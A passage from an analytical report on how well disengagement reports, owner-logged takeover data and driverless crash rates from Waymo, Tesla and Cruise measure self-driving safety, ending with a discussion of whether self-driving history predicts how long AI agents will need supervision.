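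A more elaborate reliability growth model couldn't have corrected the forecast after 2020, because Waymo changed what it was testing. The early trend implied about 160,000 miles between disengagements for 2025, eight times what Waymo reported. Companies also didn't have to reach any particular average before they launched. According to IIHS, an insurers' road safety institute, Waymo added public driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. Its California cars had averaged only about 8,000 miles between disengagements the year before.

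### The companies' objections

Waymo and Cruise changed their positions on disengagement rates in opposite directions. In early 2019, when its rate had just halved, Waymo wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling a wide variety of situations. A year later it said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do, as Claims Journal (2020) reported. Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, wrote in January 2020 that it was a "myth" that disengagements signal whether a car is ready for commercial use. Thirteen months later, Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had gone three months without a reportable disengagement, and called this a tenfold improvement.

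Their arguments are still mostly good. Waymo pointed out in 2019 that a company should expect more disengagements when it enters new territory or teaches its cars new skills, and that these are "actually a good thing" because they expose problems. The drop in 2021 fits that explanation well. Waymo added in 2021 that its tests used several vehicles and software platforms, so a single annual rate couldn't predict performance.

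Urmson objected that if outsiders judge a company by its disengagement rate, test drivers may avoid switching the system on where it might struggle. His company, Aurora, drove about 40,000 test miles on public roads in 2019, but only 13,429 of them in automated mode. Aurora also had one of the weaker rates that year, a disengagement every 95 miles, so his argument, though reasonable, also served his company's interests.

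Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, thought some of the objections were valid but others "disingenuous", because the companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. The companies could have fixed this themselves, since California already asked for details of traffic, weather and roadworks on its form.

The main argument for keeping the reports was that the public had nothing better. Claims Journal called them the only standardized measure of the technology available to the US public. Arizona and Florida attracted testing partly because they required no such disclosure. The reports showed outsiders that Apple was far from ready, and that Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 to 646 in the year before its planned launch with Uber in San Francisco. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, publicized the Nuro figures while opposing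 an Uber-backed ballot measure on injured passengers' claims. The group's motives don't change the figures, but a drop that large could also mean that Nuro had moved to harder roads.

A 2024 bill in the California Legislature would have extended disengagement reporting to cars already in commercial service. This would have filled the biggest gap in Waymo's record, but the bill didn't become law.

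### Four mismatches

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) argues that the problem is less the data than how people use it. California collected the reports to monitor testing, but others treated them as a benchmark. The paper names four ways such data can fail to support a comparison. It offers no new measurements, but its categories fit the problems in California's record rather well.

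The first is a construct mismatch, which means that the event being counted doesn't measure the ability people want to know about. The forecaster who compared takeovers with human crashes made this mistake.

An exposure mismatch occurs when events are counted without a suitable measure of how many chances they had to occur. Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, complained that most public reports didn't show whether five disengagements came in 10 miles or 10,000. That complaint is unfair to California, which required mileage. But a mile on an empty road offers fewer chances to fail than a mile downtown, and using the state's mileage for other purposes can introduce further errors. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divides 39 recorded incidents by 23.4 million test miles and finds the result comparable to the human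 rate of police-reported crashes. However, an entry in an incident database is not equivalent to a police report, and the test miles exclude commercial driving.

A domain mismatch occurs when a figure was measured under different conditions from those in the claim. Paz and colleagues measured the effect of such a difference with a small electric vehicle that delivered mail on two routes at the University of California, San Diego. With the same vehicle and safety driver, the average distance between interventions fell from 414 metres in the summer of 2019 to 283 in the autumn, when students returned and the paths filled up. If busier paths on one campus can reduce the distance by about a third, a move from the suburbs to San Francisco could easily reduce Waymo's by more.

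Lin and colleagues' last category, capture, concerns who records the evidence and how. In California the companies wrote the descriptions, chose the routes and judged which takeovers counted. Lin and colleagues ask companies to publish their definitions and assumptions so that others can check their analyses. They don't dismiss these analyses, since often only the companies have the detailed logs.

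These categories don't show which mismatch mattered most in a given case. For example, Zoox's lead over Waymo in 2025 could be due to domain, capture or both, and the public files don't contain enough information to tell which.

### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, California's DMV adopted regulations that replace disengagement reports with several narrower reports. It explained in its statement of reasons that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Stakeholders had urged the change, partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine takeovers.

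Companies must now report these things:

- **System failures.** A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilizations.** A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.
- **Hard braking.** A car in testing slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.
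- **Crashes and total mileage**, in commercial service as well as in testing.

Police officers can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the DMV, normally within 72 hours.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces that some provisions took effect immediately and that others would follow over the coming months. It doesn't specify which group includes the new data reports. Companies have had to answer the emergency telephone line within 30 seconds since 1 July. According to the Assembly's June paper, companies will no longer have to file disengagement reports, so the figures for the year to November 2025 are probably the last full set.

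The new rules cover commercial service, which was the worst omission from the old ones. Hard braking is also easier to compare across companies than disengagements, because it has a numerical threshold and doesn't depend on how nervous a driver is. It is still only a rough guide to danger, since a car may brake hard to avoid a child who has run into the road, and a car that fails to brake at all records no hard-braking event.

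System failures could prove as ambiguous as disengagements. Waymo attributed 22 of its 63 disengagements in 2017 to hardware or software discrepancies, which look like malfunctions. Another 40 involved unwanted manoeuvres, perception errors or wrong predictions about other road users, and the last involved someone else's reckless driving. A car may misjudge a cyclist even though no part is broken. The definition of a system failure also covers cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", so a company could reasonably include such mistakes or leave them out.

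The new immobilization category has a similar gap. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times, and a dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. The Assembly's paper uses the episode to illustrate the category. But it also notes that the cars eventually completed their trips, and a car that blocks a junction for half an hour and then drives off by itself doesn't meet the definition.

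## Tesla owners' records of interventions

California's reports left out Tesla's customers, and Tesla doesn't publish how often those customers take over from its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. The closest thing to a public record is the FSD Community Tracker, a website run by Elias Martinez, one of the software's first testers. Its contributors are volunteers, mostly experienced FSD users in North America. According to Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, they log each problem during the drive on the car's screen, which stores the entries until it can upload them. The site recognises its top contributors every week, which has made the logging a friendly competition.

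Contributors also judge whether each disengagement was critical. Under the site's definitions, a driver disengages FSD by steering, braking, or pressing the accelerator to avoid a rear-end collision when the car has braked for no reason. Lightly tapping the accelerator to hurry the car along doesn't count. A disengagement is critical if safety required it, for example because the car was about to run a red light or was on the wrong side of the road. It is non-critical if the driver took over because of a wrong lane, a merging problem or courtesy to another driver.

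For a forecaster, these records are in some ways better than California's data. Tesla isn't involved in collecting them, and the site separates safety takeovers from the rest, city driving from highways and one software version from another. It also estimates how many problems Tesla has fixed, by checking whether owners report the same type of disengagement again within 110 metres of the same place. But nobody checks the owners' judgement, and the sample is small. Electrek pointed out that in 2025 it covered hundreds of thousands of miles, while Tesla claimed to have 4.5 billion. Musk has nevertheless twice shared the tracker's figures approvingly, which suggests that they are not wildly different from Tesla's own.

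### From 128 miles to 1,950

In mid-2026, Dominik Roth extracted the tracker's underlying data for a blog post. For each major version of the software, he used the build with the most data, and he also included the average for all of version 14.

| Version | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 |

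The average rose fifteenfold, mostly with version 14. Anyone who looked only at versions 11 and 12 would have concluded that progress had stopped.

The average distance between critical disengagements recorded for a new version can change a lot in its first few months. In January 2025 Musk shared tracker data showing that this distance had risen on highways from 85 miles in version 12.5 to 724 in version 13.2, and he called the improvement exponential. In cities it had risen only from 21 miles to 40 (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing*). Once owners had logged nearly twice as many miles on version 13, the highway figure fell to 624. Electrek calculated that the average for all roads was then 489 miles, or 2.7 times that of version 12.5, although Tesla had promised five to six times.

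### The apparent collapse after version 14.1

Tesla released version 14.1 to a limited group of customers in October 2025. After they had logged a little over 4,000 miles, the average distance between critical disengagements was 732 miles, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding*. That average was based on only about six critical disengagements, so the true figure could easily have been between 340 and 2,000 miles. The reported average then climbed above 9,000 miles. When Tesla offered version 14.2 to about 1.5 million cars with a free trial, the average fell to about 1,600 miles, and some people concluded that the software had become much worse.

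| Version | Miles per critical disengagement | Drives with a critical disengagement | Drives with no disengagement of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | 444 | 35 in 1,000 | 80% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 2 in 1,000 | 84% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 11 in 1,000 | 83% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 10 in 1,000 | 65% |

Roth used records from 387 testers to consider three explanations. One was that inexperienced trial users were taking over more readily, but excluding them did not restore the old average. On version 14.2, critical disengagements occurred on 11 drives in 1,000 with or without testers who had less than 50 miles.

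To find out whether the software had become worse, he compared the same people's drives on versions 13 and 14. Only 17 testers had usable data on both. Twelve of them did at least as well on version 14, and the average share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because if each tester had been equally likely to improve or get worse, 12 or more of the 17 would have improved about 7% of the time. The 17 were also unusual, because the tracker gives a tester a usable rate only after at least one critical disengagement, and 76% of the records for version 14 had none. The comparison also can't show whether 14.2 was worse than 14.1, which is what people were arguing about.

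Roth attributed most of the drop to a small early sample. A few users had unusually clean drives on version 14.1, and the average fell to a realistic level as more people drove. He is probably right that the peak was unreliable, since the average had been 732 miles shortly before, and a twelvefold improvement within one version is hard to believe. When he included testers with less than 50 miles, the rate of critical disengagements on 14.1 tripled to 6 drives in 1,000.

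Two of his other arguments don't work, however. He calls the confidence interval for 14.1 extremely wide, but in his code it runs from 9,138 to 9,388 miles. Owners would have had to log nearly 200 million miles to measure the average that precisely, so the interval must be wrong. He also argues that the share of drives without a critical disengagement barely changed between 14.1 and 14.2, falling from 99.8% to 98.9%. But the share of drives with one rose more than fivefold, from 0.2% to 1.1%, which almost exactly matches the fall in miles between critical disengagements.

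Roth doesn't give the number of miles behind the 9,263 figure. If the count still included the six or so disengagements from the first 4,000 miles, owners must have driven at least 55,000 miles on version 14.1 for the average to be that high. With that many miles, chance alone would be a poor explanation for the drop, and it would be more likely that the early users drove on easier roads or were slower to take over.

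Build 14.3.2 does seem to have been worse. In version 14.3, the share of drives with no disengagement of any kind fell from 83% to 65%, which Roth traced to this build. Tesla had rewritten its compiler for it, the program that translates its code for the car's computer. Owners complained that the car braked for no reason and made navigation mistakes, though critical disengagements didn't become more common. The build also added a more structured way to log the reasons for disengagements, which may have led owners to record more of them. Build 14.3.3 was already doing better.

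### A forecast of 2031

Roth then asked when Tesla would reach the level at which Waymo had removed its drivers. Waymo's test cars in California averaged about 30,000 miles between disengagements in 2020. Roth treated these as city miles, and because about 62% of the miles in the tracker are city miles, he converted the figure to 48,000 miles on all roads, roughly 25 times the average for version 14. He fitted an exponential trend to the six averages from version 10 to version 14, weighting each twice as heavily as the one before. On that trend, the average doubles every 0.97 years and reaches 48,000 miles around 2031, with a range from 2030 to 2033.

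Roth's range of dates looks too narrow. His 90% interval for the average spans about a factor of 100 by 2032. At his rate of doubling, a hundredfold increase takes more than six years, so the range should be about twice as wide.

The last figure, 1,950 miles, has half of the total weight. It is higher than the averages for both 14.2 and 14.3, so it presumably includes the data from 14.1 that Roth had just dismissed. Using the 14.3 average instead delays the date by only a few months.

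He also dated build 13.2.9 to mid-2024, but Tesla released it in May 2025, according to Hetzner. Correcting the date still gives a forecast of about 2031, because the low figures from 2022 make the trend less steep. But a forecaster who used only the last thirteen months, when the average rose from 395 to 1,950 miles, would have found it doubling about every five and a half months and predicted August 2028.

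As with California's data, the choice of target changes the predicted date by years. Electrek's Fred Lambert thought Tesla would need about 10,000 miles between interventions even for driverless use in a restricted area. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on FSD, set a much higher target: the average distance between collisions for human drivers, which Electrek put at 700,000 miles.

| Target | Miles per critical disengagement | Date on Roth's trend |
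|---|---|---|
| Lambert's estimate for a restricted area | 10,000 | Autumn 2028 |
| Waymo's California rate in 2021, converted as Roth did | 12,800 | Early 2029 |
| Waymo's California rate in 2020, converted as Roth did | 48,000 | Late 2030 |
| Human collisions, Elluswamy's target | 700,000 | Summer 2034 |

Tesla gave its first taxi rides without a monitor in January 2026, months before Roth made his forecast. All four targets give dates at least two and a half years too late for Tesla's taxis. The trend would have given the right month only with a target of about 1,500 miles, which none of these people proposed. Roth was mainly writing about owners' cars, which he expected to become driverless on all roads at about the same time through a software update. Owners still have to watch the road, so he could still be right about those cars.

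### Driverless miles against takeovers

Tesla's total driverless mileage grew from 380,000 miles in late July 2026 to 1 million six weeks later, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). In its best week up to late October, Tesla drove 558,000 miles with no monitor aboard, 438,000 of them in Austin. By comparison, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

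In early December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles without saying whether it included miles driven with a monitor, as Kothari observed in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The total probably excluded them, because driverless miles alone could account for it. Tesla had reported about 3.1 million driverless miles by 18 October, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), and the fleet was averaging about 230,000 miles a day by early December, according to smoothY蓝波's *特斯拉Robotaxi累计里程超1609万公里* (2026). If the fleet's daily mileage rose steadily from October's rate to December's, it would have driven the other 7 million miles by then.

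The owners' average in the tracker rose by only 7% from version 14.2 to version 14.3, far less than Tesla's weekly mileage. That mileage grew because Tesla put more cars on the road for longer hours, so it is no better a measure of reliability than the 10-billion-mile target was. At one critical disengagement every 1,750 miles, an owner would have taken over for safety about 320 times in the taxis' best week in October and more than 900 times in a week in December, but the taxis had nobody inside who could take over.

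### How the taxis could run without monitors

One explanation is that Roth's threshold was wrong, because many of the takeovers are probably only precautions, as in California. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 24 driverless crashes in federal records over nearly 2 million miles through September. Owners would have taken over for safety about 1,100 times in that distance. Either most of these takeovers prevent something less serious than a crash, or the taxis drive better than owners' cars.

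Roth's comparison with Waymo was also unreliable, because it set the judgements of Tesla's volunteers against those of Waymo's trained drivers, who were using California's definition. Waymo had no fixed threshold, since it opened to the public in San Francisco soon after its average distance between interventions had dropped sharply. This is good evidence that 48,000 miles was not necessary for launching, though it doesn't show that Tesla's much lower figure was safe enough.

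The limited service area may have made the taxis' task easier, but the choice of state can't explain all of the 25-fold gap. Most of Tesla's taxis run in Texas and Florida. Location clearly matters in Roth's data, where owners averaged 2,524 miles between critical disengagements in Texas, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. Owners in Florida had logged 13,845 miles without any, which is enough to show an average of at least 4,600 miles. But the Texas average was only about 30% higher than the average for all owners, and taxis spend more of their time on city streets, where the average for version 14.3 was 853 miles.

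Choosing particular streets and preparing the software for them might do more. Tesla's taxis run a modified version of FSD, which Motorhead presumes is safer. Martinez thought in July 2025 that it performed much like the public version, because it made similar mistakes, such as driving in the wrong lane. The taxis' service area is also no longer small. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队里程破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026) reports that Tesla enlarged its Austin zone by 56% in December, to 689 square miles. That is nearly fourteen times the area in which Waymo opened near Phoenix.

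Remote help could also have filled some of the gap. Tesla later replaced the staff in following cars with occasional remote control, according to Dow. TechSpot reported that Tesla told Senator Ed Markey in March 2026 that its remote operators may take direct control of a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo told the senator that it had never used remote driving for driving tasks, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

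An operator limited to 10 mph can free a stuck car, but can't take over from one that is about to run a red light at 40 mph. In four of the five crashes that Motorhead found with a remote operator driving, the taxi had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took control. Remote driving therefore seems to replace a different kind of takeover from those that owners call critical. We can't tell how many it replaces. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered Markey disclosed how often their remote staff step in. Waymo did disclose that it has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which is far too few to watch each car continuously. A similar figure for Tesla would show whether its operators could be acting as remote safety drivers.

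Tesla may have accepted a lower standard of safety. Elluswamy's own test required 700,000 miles between critical interventions, and owners' cars were going less than 1% of that distance. Tesla may have much better figures for its taxis, but it hasn't published them. Musk also has a strong reason to expand quickly, because the targets in his pay package include a million robotaxis in operation. In July 2025, when monitors were still riding in the taxis, Martinez told Hetzner that Tesla should never have launched even ten of them.

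Tesla's caution in 2026 counts against this. The company began with a few cars, had staff follow them and took months to reach its first million driverless miles. A company that didn't care about the risk would presumably have skipped those steps. But the fleet has since grown far faster than the rate of owners' takeovers has fallen. The tracker can't show whether the taxis are safe enough, because it records drives with a person there to correct the car.

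## Driverless miles and crash rates

Only driverless miles show directly how much harm a self-driving system does without a driver to intervene. When a test driver takes the wheel, engineers can only simulate what the car would have done next. With nobody at the wheel, a mistake continues until the car recovers, gets stuck or hits something.

Supervised cars can have a low crash rate without being ready to drive alone. In 2017 Eric Teoh and David Kidd of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Google's cars, which carried test drivers, crashed 64% less often than human drivers. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger found almost the same reduction, 68%, for Waymo's driverless cars. Nobody could have told from the 2017 figure how much of the reduction was due to the test drivers.

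### From 74,000 miles to over 300 million

Waymo drove 74,000 rider-only miles in Phoenix in 2020. It had passed one million miles by February 2023, when Waymo (2023) reported two collisions in that distance serious enough for a human driver to report to the police. The total was 127 million by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and Waymo gives 271.3 million for June 2026 on its safety page. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it was over 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

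That was probably an understatement. FutureSearch reports that Waymo's weekly driverless mileage rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 to 6 million by 24 November, which would bring the total to roughly 380 million. The June figure also exactly matches the combined total for five areas (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta), so it seems to leave out the newer cities.

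### The IIHS study

Mileage is evidence about safety only when combined with a count of crashes. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, many of them duplicates, to 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of the incidents, mostly because the car was off the public road, a person was driving it, or the event was too minor to count as a crash.

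The three authors then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%), and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver.

Over about 50 million driverless miles, that makes 1.28 crashes per million. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06, based on police reports and 222 billion miles. Both figures exclude freeways. Allowing for chance, Waymo's rate was between 25% and 40% of the human rate. The judgement about the police was subjective, but every "maybe" counted against the cars.

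Austin was the exception, where Waymo had 3.6 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 3.48. But Waymo had only two such crashes there, in under 600,000 miles, so its true rate could have been from 0.4 to 13. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and Waymo calculated that its injury crash rate there was 84% below the human benchmark.

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023. It found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, but Waymo's rate was based on about three crashes. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's rate is 0.67 against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. IIHS used a different method and found an 81% reduction in injury crashes.

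A third comparison uses insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re found 76% fewer property damage claims over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily injury claims. A later study by Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage, since the reductions were still 86% and 90% when the study compared Waymo only with cars built from 2018 to 2021.

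None of these studies measures deaths well. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison, as expected from Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

### Which human driver?

Waymo builds its benchmark from police reports and mileage in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, then raises the number of injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that drivers don't report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

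It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because it counts its own that way. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a taxi fleet with the crash figure makes the fleet look nearly 80% worse than it should.

IIHS did not correct for unreported crashes or for location. The table compares injury crashes per million miles under the two approaches.

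| City | Human rate, IIHS | IIHS rate corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's reduction, by IIHS data | Waymo's reduction, by its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 81% | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 77% | 65% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 76% | 90% |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 100% (no injury crashes) | 84% |

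In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for almost all of the difference between the benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times higher than IIHS's after the correction, presumably because IIHS averaged over a wide urban area while Waymo gave more weight to the dense centre. Waymo's choices don't always favour its cars. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, it credits them with a smaller reduction than IIHS does, partly because it counts nearly every alleged injury against them.

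Empty cars make the injury comparison too favourable to Waymo. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted, so fewer people could be hurt. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent than the benchmark. So empty cars can't explain most of the difference in injury rates.

Streetsblog USA (2026) objected that the average human driver is far too low a bar. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, sober driver in some of its tests, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

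### Tesla's shorter record

The choice of benchmark matters even more for Tesla. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles up to early 2026. It put Tesla's crash rate at 3.5, 4 or nearly 9 times the human rate, depending on whether people crash every 200,000, 229,000 or 500,000 miles. At IIHS's human rate for Austin, people would be expected to have 2.8 police-reported crashes in that distance. Tesla's rate would be five times the human rate if all 14 crashes were serious enough to report to police, but about the same if only 22% were, as in the IIHS sample.

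The true share was probably above 22%, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents in June 2025, the month Tesla's service began. TechSpot noted that Tesla heavily redacted its early reports, so outsiders couldn't check this. Most of those miles were also driven with a monitor in the car, so they have the same weakness as Google's pre-2017 record.

Tesla's unmonitored record is smaller but more useful. In July 2026 its AI chief claimed "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), but "notable" could exclude many incidents. Federal data for the month to mid-July list two crashes. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, emphasised that the Tesla was stationary in both. That isn't unusual, since Waymo's cars were stopped in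 28 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted. Electrek attributed an earlier quiet month to how little Tesla's taxis were driving.

Motorhead counted 24 driverless Tesla crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million. The closest equivalent for Waymo is 372 driverless crashes of any severity in the IIHS sample, or about 7.4 per million miles. Tesla's rate looks worse, especially since Waymo had to report more of its trivial crashes, though Tesla's early cars may have driven on harder streets. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports that the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi without a steering wheel, had eight crashes within two months of its launch. That count is hard to interpret without the Cybercab's mileage.

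A letter on the website of Senator Markey's office criticises Tesla for counting a crash in a privately owned car only if its software was on within the previous five seconds, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. Under Tesla's rule, a crash would not count if the driver took control six seconds before it.

### Cruise's last months

Cruise's accident on 2 October 2023 is a good test of whether such figures can predict a failure that ends a service. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the accident for Cruise, found that the car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over because its software mistook the collision for a side impact.

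Cruise said its cars had by then driven about 5 million miles without a driver. When it recalled 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in 5 million miles was between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have seen no sign of the problem before the accident.

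Cruise's overall crash rate looks more like a warning, at least in hindsight. IIHS counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. Over 5 million miles, that is about 8 per million, roughly three times the rate IIHS found for either Waymo or human drivers in San Francisco in 2023. Some of the gap may be due to dense streets and night driving, and Waymo's rate came from only about six crashes. But Cruise didn't publish the detailed mileage needed for a fair comparison. It had instead announced that its cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, based on a benchmark that included minor collisions.

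Even a correct crash rate would not have shown that the car might pull over with someone underneath it, or how Cruise would handle the aftermath. California's DMV suspended the permits partly because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The more visible warnings came from San Francisco's fire department, which complained for months that driverless cars, including Waymo's, were getting in its way. Crash rates don't count such obstructions unless there is a collision. That August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

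### Remote help and recalls

Cruise also relied heavily on remote staff, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, *The New York Times* reported in November 2023. Cruise's chief executive replied that the cars received help 2% to 4% of the time, and that many requests for help resolved themselves before anyone looked. Waymo had one assisted stop every 206 miles in California in the summer of 2026. The Cruise and Waymo figures don't measure the same thing, but the gap is so wide that Waymo's cars almost certainly needed less help.

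Waymo says on its safety page that an outside auditor approved its remote assistance programme, but it gives no rate of assisted stops. If California's rate held nationwide in the spring of 2026, Waymo's roughly 70 agents on duty would each have handled fewer than two stops an hour. They would have had plenty of spare time on an ordinary day, but hundreds of cars can need help at once, as they did during San Francisco's power cut.

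Recalls, which for driverless taxis usually mean a software update, reveal particular faults that an average conceals. Waymo's have included these:

- In February 2024 it recalled 444 cars after two of them hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes.
- That June it recalled 672 after one drove into a utility pole.
- In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 because of collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.
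- In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 because they could drive past stopped school buses.

The first is a small example of correlated failure, since both cars made the same mistake about the same truck. The school bus fault is the most worrying because a car can illegally pass many buses before it hits a child, and until then the fault doesn't affect its crash rate.

### Could these figures have predicted anything?

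Nobody could have used driverless crash rates to predict when the first driverless service would start, because those rates don't exist until a company has removed its drivers. They also came too late to predict Waymo's expansion to its second city, San Francisco, where it began driverless rides in 2022, before it had driven its first million rider-only miles. By the 3/n rule, it would have needed about 2 million miles without an injury to show that it injured people less often than human drivers.

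By late 2023, Waymo had recorded three injury crashes in 7.14 million miles, enough to show a rate well below the human one. By the end of 2024 it had driven about 50 million miles. Waymo (2026) cited its record over 127 million miles when it raised $16 billion in February 2026. The company said the money would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had opened nine more by the end of October. Its safety record made expansion plausible but did not reliably indicate how fast it would happen.

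Crash rates in Waymo's older cities predicted those in its newer ones fairly well. Its injury crash rate is 0.56 per million miles in Phoenix, 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Austin and Atlanta, which it added later, have rates of 0.52 and 0.81. These rates are useful evidence about safety in a city like Dallas, but weaker evidence for Denver, because none of the five areas gets much snow. They also don't cover freeways.

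However, companies have expanded without a good published record. By September 2026, Tesla was running taxis without monitors in six cities with fewer than 2 million driverless miles. Cruise was expanding to other cities in 2023 with a crash rate that now looks high. Crash rates seem more useful for judging whether a service should expand than for predicting whether it will.

### Safety reviews before launch

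Developers had an earlier signal. Waymo tests each proposed software release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and the operations around it. It also completes a safety case before letting the cars drive without a human driver. Waymo (2026) has published the criteria, but outsiders don't see how close a release came to failing.

Some of the evidence for these reviews doesn't require driverless miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, near Phoenix, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Simulations like this can test dangerous situations that a small fleet might not encounter for years, but only ones that have already happened.

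Private reviews can also be wrong. Waymo's employees thought in 2017 that the cars were ready, and Cruise was confident enough to start charging for rides sixteen months before its accident. But the public can see when a company acts on its review by removing the drivers. Waymo removed them in Chandler three years before it opened the service to the public, whereas the four cities for which it announced their removal in July 2026 all had public riders by mid-September.

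## Whether self-driving is a fair guide to AI agents

Several researchers have used the history of driverless cars to forecast how long people will have to keep watching AI agents. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Cars gave impressive demonstrations many years before they could drive without a person ready to take over.
- Rare failures caused most of that delay.
- AI agents face the same kind of rare failures.
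- Agents will therefore also need supervision for years after their demonstrations look convincing.

Brooks made a stricter version of this argument in 2019. He reasoned that a machine with general human-level intelligence could drive a car, so it can't arrive before cars that drive themselves everywhere, which Urmson had just predicted would take 30 to 50 years. This holds for a machine that can do everything a person can, but an agent that only writes software doesn't have to drive. Brooks came closer to the argument above when a reader offered him a motorway ride in a Tesla. He replied that "average case performance does not include edge case performance", and that the edge cases were delaying deployment.

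Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that the gap between a demonstration and a product is especially large where failure does serious harm. He put production software in this category because one mistake can leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the delay to a slow feedback loop. Better software let cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. Cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same "capability-reliability gap" has held back agents, although they concede that booking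 travel is far less consequential than driving.

### Christiano's bets

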